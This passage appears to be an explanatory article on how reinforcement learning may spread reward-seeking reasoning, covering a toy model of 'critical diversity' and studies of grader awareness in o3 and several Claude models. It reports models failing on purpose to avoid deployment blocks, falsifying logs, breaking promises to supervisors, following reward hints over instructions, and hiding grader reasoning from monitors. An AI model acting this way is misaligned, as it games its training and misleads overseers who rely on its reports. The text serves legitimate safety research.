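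With a propensity of 0.01, a reward-seeking skill of 0.6, a local skill of 0.4 and all learnabilities equal to 1, the push on the propensity is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.00198. The push on the local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.238, which is 120 times as large. Under these equations, the local skill catches up with the reward-seeking skill when the propensity has risen only from 1% to about 1.003%. After that, reward-seeking attempts earn less than other attempts and the propensity falls.

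Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if local habits improve slowly enough. It can also win without an initial advantage if its skill is very easy to learn. At a propensity of 0.01, though, it gets so little practice that its skill would have to be 99 times as learnable as the local skill to improve as fast.

### Critical diversity

The balance changes when the model trains on many environments at once. Thinking about the grader on one task may make the model more likely to do so on others, while a trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere. If each environment passes a fraction $c$ of an update to every other one, $N$ identical environments multiply the corresponding learnability by

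$$1+(N-1)\,c$$

Suppose the environments share the propensity completely ($c=1$) but share neither skill ($c=0$). With 120 environments, the push on the propensity initially equals the push on the local skill, but the propensity is so low that it grows slowly at first and peaks below 2% before the local skill catches up. With 200 environments, it peaks at about 3%. With about 300, it passes 50% while reward-seeking still has the advantage. Most attempts then practise the reward-seeking skill, and the local skill never overtakes it.

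*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In this example it is roughly inversely proportional to the starting propensity, so a propensity of 0.001 would require about 3,000 environments. This fits the essay's main result, that plotting the two quantities on logarithmic scales gives an approximately straight line. A rarer thought therefore needs more varied training to spread, but in this model rarity alone doesn't prevent it from spreading.

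Sharing the reward-seeking skill as well lowers the threshold. With about a hundred environments, that skill improves at least as fast as the local one from the start, so the gap never closes. Sharing the local skill raises the threshold. If all three quantities transfer completely, adding environments speeds everything up without changing the outcome. Even 10% transfer of the local skill would prevent reward-seeking from winning in this example, because the propensity could then never be more than ten times as learnable as the local skill, however many environments there were.

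The prediction that varied training favors reward-seeking therefore depends heavily on how poorly ordinary skills transfer. The essay also reports simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting point and learnability, with more transfer between similar environments. Greater diversity still favored reward-seeking, but the simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. The critical numbers mean little because the simulations rescaled the distances between environments to make the results comparable.

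### Objections to the toy model

Commenters questioned the division into reward-seeking and local skill. Arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work are useful in many environments, but they aren't reward-seeking. A real model has many such general skills, and each can reduce reward-seeking's initial advantage. The equations include all of them in $s_L$, which is one reason to doubt that $s_L$ transfers as badly as the example requires.

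Another commenter wanted the model to include the network resources that reward-seeking uses. If one general reward-seeking skill could replace thousands of separate habits, training might favor it when the network's capacity is limited. If reward-seeking has to use the local skill in each environment anyway, it takes extra resources, and improving the local skill may work better. Including resource use could therefore change the model's result in either direction.

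According to a clarification posted under the essay, the two classes distinguish taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimizing for it. A commenter also objected that this conflates whether an agent plans ahead or acts from habit with whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as something it can change. For instance, an agent could plan carefully to exploit a badly written reward function and never consider altering the function itself. The equations also don't cover attempts that contain a passing remark about the grader that has no effect on the answer.

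The essay describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including the all-or-nothing classes, the simple addition of transfers between environments, and the treatment of reward-seeking as a single quantity. It also assumes that improving the local skill doesn't help reward-seeking attempts. In practice, a model that has learned to program can use that ability whether or not it is thinking about the grader. Accounting for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach, because improvements in the local skill would also help reward-seeking attempts.

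According to the essay, existing training runs are too complicated to test these assumptions one at a time. It proposes giving a language model a known skill gap and a higher starting propensity, and training it first on each environment separately, then on several together. Researchers could measure the transfer directly and see whether a lower starting propensity is enough when there are more environments.

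### A fit to real training runs

A newer study has fitted part of this mathematics to data, though not for reward-seeking thoughts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes how it predicted changes in its model's behavior during reinforcement learning. For a behavior that occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, with log-odds $L=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, it uses

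$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is how much more reward the behavior earns than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group of attempts, and $\kappa\eta$ is a learning constant. The equation has the same form as the one for the propensity in *Physics of RL*. If $g$ stays constant, a behavior that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%.

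Reflection measured $\pi$ and $g$ before training, from a few dozen groups of attempts, and fitted $\kappa\eta$ on one completed run. A companion equation, in which reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the ceiling set by pass@k alone. The behavior equation also predicted whether training would strengthen or suppress certain misbehaviors under different reward functions. Reflection used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and heavy use of templates.

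The correlation is good evidence for the equation about reward, but it doesn't directly test the one about behavior. A visible habit such as excessive formatting is also easier to count than a reason for acting. Still, the results make it more plausible that frequency and advantage together can predict how training changes a behavior. Reflection also had to raise the starting frequency of one behavior so that reinforcement learning could strengthen it. Its model rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so the company first trained it to imitate examples of doing so.

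*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) had less success with Tülu 3, a different family of models. It tracked habits from imitation training through two later stages, preference learning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some habits grew and others shrank, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. They suspected that the preference data would explain some of the changes. Reflection's method makes the corresponding measurement by scoring how much reward each behavior earns before it makes a prediction.

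Measuring the advantage of reward-seeking reasoning only at the start of training could lead to a wrong prediction about whether it will spread. In the single-environment example, this reasoning initially earns 0.2 more than the alternatives, so an equation with a constant $g$ predicts that it will spread, while the toy model predicts that it will barely grow and then decline because the local skill catches up. Measuring $g$ repeatedly during training, separately for attempts with and without reward-seeking reasoning, would show which prediction is right.

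## Observations of reward-seeking in the training of production models

OpenAI and Anthropic have measured how common reward-seeking reasoning is at several points in their training runs. Anthropic also has some evidence about how much reward this reasoning earns.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) follows the reasoning model o3 through a part of its reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. Metagaming here means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run on a program after the model submits it. The reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or can't decide whether it is in training or in a test.

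OpenAI tested checkpoints of the model on capability evaluations, which were hard engineering tasks, and on alignment evaluations, which put the model in situations where it might lie, cheat or fail on purpose. Over this part of training, the share of alignment-evaluation responses in which the model said it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on the capability evaluations, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both. The model had not trained on alignment environments, so reward never acted directly on what it wrote in them, and the habit must have spread there from other tasks.

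In Log Falsification, an evaluation in which the model records values above a required limit and may have an incentive to alter them, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The rise there was therefore not just a result of the model writing more and having more chances to mention a grader. Another comparison used two versions of a question-answering test. In the original version, the model learns that a score above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In the alternative version, a score below the threshold blocks it. Talk of being evaluated increased over training only in the original version, where the model could avoid being blocked by failing on purpose. The model is told in both versions that it is in an evaluation, so training did not simply make it mention evaluations more often.

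The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in this period and became more common later. Their meaning also shifted, with a larger share of uses referring to something outside the story that was observing or scoring the model. OpenAI found these words only through extensive manual reading, so a search for obvious terms such as "reward" would have undercounted the reasoning. The model also wrote "Redwood", an AI safety organization, for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation. In the five alignment evaluations that OpenAI examined most closely, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

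Reward for solving engineering problems is very unlikely to have taught the model that name, so at least some of this reasoning probably draws on pretraining text. The rate was already 2% when the measurements began, so training had something to amplify from that point. But the measurements cover only part of the reinforcement learning, and OpenAI gives no rate for the base model, so they can't show how the initial 2% arose.

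It is less clear why reward would favor these thoughts. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments, so metagaming can't have been reinforced mostly for helping the model cheat. It may have helped the model do its tasks properly, just as a programmer who expects hidden tests takes more care with unusual inputs. OpenAI suspects that metagaming is useful in many kinds of environment, and *Physics of RL* predicts a critical diversity in roughly that situation. But OpenAI did not compare the rewards of attempts with and without metagaming, or vary the number of environments. Some of the reasoning may also be vestigial.

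The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide to its actions. In one evaluation, the model is asked to fill in a private survey and then give a safety board a copy, which it could falsify. Over training, o3 considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn reward in this evaluation, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start.

### After safety training

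OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The table compares a late checkpoint from the capabilities stage with the released model.

| Evaluation | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Question answering with a reason to fail | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Metagaming almost disappeared from the Log Falsification evaluation, hardly changed in another and more than doubled in a third. OpenAI notes that a model could get through safety training by revising its guess about what the training environments reward, without acquiring the intended motives. It could not yet tell whether the model improved on Log Falsification because it had learned to be honest for good reasons or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

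The reasoning is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The two samples come from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

### A choice between an instruction and a reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of o3 checkpoints. The prompt asks for a number but includes a stray field suggesting that odd numbers earn reward, contrary to the instruction. The task has so little backstory that there is hardly any question of whether the scenario is real.

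The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released model, across several wordings of the instruction. The model did not follow the hint when the field had an unattractive name, such as "cost" or "loss", and over training it became more likely to follow "score" and "grade". This suggests that it was not simply assuming it was supposed to use such a conspicuous hint. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning.

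This comes close to the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since the model can either get the apparent reward or do what the user asked. But it falls well short of Turner's criteria, because picking numbers is only one kind of task and the model only tries to satisfy the grader, not to change the reward signal.

Commenters disagreed about whether the model wanted reward for its own sake. One argued that only a model that cares about reward in the current episode would take such obvious bait, because a schemer would reveal itself for almost no gain. Redwood's honest test relies on the same reasoning.

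A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning gave several reasons for doubt. Nobody had yet trained the model to seem aligned, so it had little reason to expect that seeming misaligned would harm it. It might also judge, perhaps correctly, that no company would do expensive retraining over such a minor offence. And a model with a long-term goal might have sought reward successfully for so long that it no longer needed to think about the goal. The researcher couldn't tell from the written reasoning which explanation was right, because the model often went back and forth at length and persuaded itself that the hint was intended or that nobody would check. The researcher concluded that we can't tell what kind of reward-seeker the model is, which seems right for this experiment because all of these motives can produce the same result.

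### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A capable model may also disbelieve a hint in its prompt or recognize it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a model that decided to follow users' preferences because it expected graders to reward that choice. This model would look obedient from its behavior alone. Reading a model's reasoning also misses cases. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of responses but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning the grader in writing.

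*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter account of the same study. It defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. The researchers change that belief before the test begins. They have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that treat an invented fact as true, and then train the model under study to predict the text.

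One invented fact is that OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. Teaching one such preference takes about 4,600 documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond to it, because a model trained on them could otherwise imitate that response.

Teaching this fact alone would not reveal reward-seeking, because if the model began to write comprehensions, it might be trying to please the grader or it might have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues had this problem with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which European Union law favored comprehensions, the model wrote them because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

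Their solution is to give another authority the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ while an authority $D$, such as users, prefers the alternative $\neg f$. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where each rate is the share of that copy's programs that use $f$. If the copies write comprehensions 70% and 40% of the time, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that mostly served users would have a negative gap.

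A simplified calculation shows why the documents need to give the grader and users opposite preferences. Suppose a model writes comprehensions at a rate of $0.5+ag+bu$. Here $g$ is +1 if the model believes the grader wants them and −1 if it believes the grader doesn't, $u$ is the same for users, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights on each. If the documents mention only the grader and the model assumes that users agree, then $u=g$ and the two copies differ by $2(a+b)$. This difference is 0.6 whether the model follows only the grader ($a=0.3$, $b=0$) or only users ($a=0$, $b=0.3$). If the documents give the grader and users opposite preferences, then $u=-g$ and the difference is $2(a-b)$, which is +0.6 for the model that follows the grader and −0.6 for the model that follows users.

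The gap therefore measures how much more the grader influences the model than users do. It is zero when both have equal influence, and it can grow either because the grader's influence increases or because the users' influence decreases.

### How the gap grew

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to o3 checkpoints from before safety training, using 14 coding evaluations and three neutral choices of coding style (comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling). On average, the gap in the grader's favor trended upward over training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. In pairings without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little.

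This suggests that the grader's influence increased, although the result would be the same if every other authority's influence had fallen equally. It is also possible that later checkpoints recalled facts about graders more readily while coding, because they had spent longer on graded coding tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that rates of recalling the documents during the tests were low in some environments.

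Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The documents now stated either that the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. In the evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke this promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

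| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Rates near 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the study also uses log-odds, which don't have this limit. Believing that the grader rewards finishing raised the log-odds of a broken promise by about 0.75 in the early checkpoint (multiplying the odds by about 2) and by about 4.2 in the late one (multiplying them by about 68). The gap was also small early and large late in Log Falsification.

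Before receiving any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, perhaps because the model had already assumed this. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought the rate well below its starting level, possibly because all of them drew attention to honesty.

### Checking the method on known cases

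Because o3's aims are unknown, Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose aims they had reason to know. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the authority that each copy was trained to please.

They then tested models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. For the hacker based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A hacker based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly. Redwood trained the models to hack deliberately, so the 86-point gap shows that the method can detect a strong tendency but not that ordinary training produces one. The 33-point gap may be more relevant to ordinary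 training, since it comes from the model as released.

This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning made a production model more reward-seeking, because it shows that the model's actions depend on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show where the tendency began. The early checkpoint already had a 16-point gap on honesty, and pretraining could have supplied both the idea of a grader and some inclination to satisfy one. The method also can't distinguish seeking reward as an end from seeking it as a means to something else.

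Turner's criteria are also still unmet. A model that breaks its promise finishes the task and earns the reward, so it doesn't have to give up one for the other, and it doesn't try to alter the reward signal.

### Grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic publishes a report, called a system card, with each major model. Its *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls growing speculation about graders the most concerning trend in that model's training. Anthropic used another Claude model to review several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that in roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent.

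Some cases came from tasks that gave no explicit sign of grading. In one, an early version of the model was asked to prepare a social media post for a business, and it listed what "the grader" would probably check. It was reasonable for the model to guess that it was being graded, since there were indirect clues, such as a bare computer with a single usable application. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning about grading in the final model.

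Anthropic looked for thoughts that the model didn't write down by using a natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's activations into short descriptions. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and had a Claude-based classifier decide whether any description reflected reasoning about a grader.

| What Anthropic counted | Share of training episodes |
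|---|---|
| Written speculation that departs from the task's intent | about 0.1% |
| Unwritten awareness of a grader that the prompt didn't mention | about 5% |
| Awareness that seems to exploit the grader | 0.5% |

These rates count different things, so they don't show that the model has fifty hidden thoughts about gaming a grader for each one it writes down. Much of the 5% could be just an expectation that something will check the work. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and many of those may be harmless.

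The 5% figure may be too low because the tool examined few tokens. If one token in a hundred showed signs of awareness, a random sample of 50 would include no such token in about 61% of episodes. But the tool's output can also include false content, which would make the figure too high. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates.

Outwardly, Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and made fewer misleading claims about its own success. Anthropic asked another Claude model to review the assessment, and it objected that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

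### Suppressing the awareness in a later model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, released in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes a test of whether grader awareness affects behavior. Anthropic ran the test on a different version of the model and warns that the results might differ significantly for the released one.

The company sorted coding environments by the risk that the model could exploit an AI grader for extra reward. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk group, and awareness that looked exploitative occurred almost only there. Grader awareness also grew over training, mainly in the high-risk group. A separate monitor that read only the written reasoning also detected an increase but flagged far fewer episodes. Most of the awareness was passive, and passive awareness also increased more clearly.

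In o3, metagaming spread to evaluations unlike anything in its training. In this model, however, awareness grew mostly in environments where thinking about the grader could increase reward. This looks more like a habit specific to those environments than a general one, though it could also be a general habit that certain cues trigger.

To find out how grader awareness affected the model's behavior, Anthropic compared the model's activations on a short text about writing code with its activations on similar texts that mentioned grading. The differences served as directions representing grader awareness. Anthropic then shifted the model's activations along these directions, away from grading, while the model worked in high-risk environments. The shift was small enough to leave output quality almost unchanged.

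The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. The part of its reward that depended on such behavior also fell, most of all with the direction that referred most specifically to exploiting a grader. The content of the solutions changed much less than their presentation.

The fall in reward when thoughts about graders are suppressed is the most direct sign in these studies that such thoughts receive credit. If suppressing a thought lowers reward, the thought probably helps produce actions with a positive advantage. Because activations are internal steps in the model's computation, backpropagation can reinforce them even when the model writes nothing about grading.

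Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic. Anthropic also rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the prompts.

Anthropic's measurements track the model's awareness of being graded as it grows, but don't show how it began. The model very likely had the concept of a grader from pretraining, and reinforcement learning may mainly have tied that concept to particular environments. The measurements also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. A model that adds self-praise to a solution is arguably influencing its grader, but this is far from reliably sacrificing the task for the reward, as Turner's criteria require. Suppressing the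 awareness did not cause any egregious rise in misaligned tendencies, which is some evidence that the model's good behavior did not depend entirely on thoughts of being graded.

### Later models

Developers now look for these thoughts routinely. In April, Anthropic examined training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model was thinking about the grader without saying so in its output. In late June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote significantly more often than previous models about being evaluated, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. A model can notice that it is being tested without caring about the result, so such writing is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a change in behavior when the model's beliefs about the grader change.

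Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has a separate section on written grader awareness in training. Mythos 5.1 is also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. If models keep getting better at this, written thoughts about graders could decline because models think about graders less or only because they write fewer of those thoughts down.
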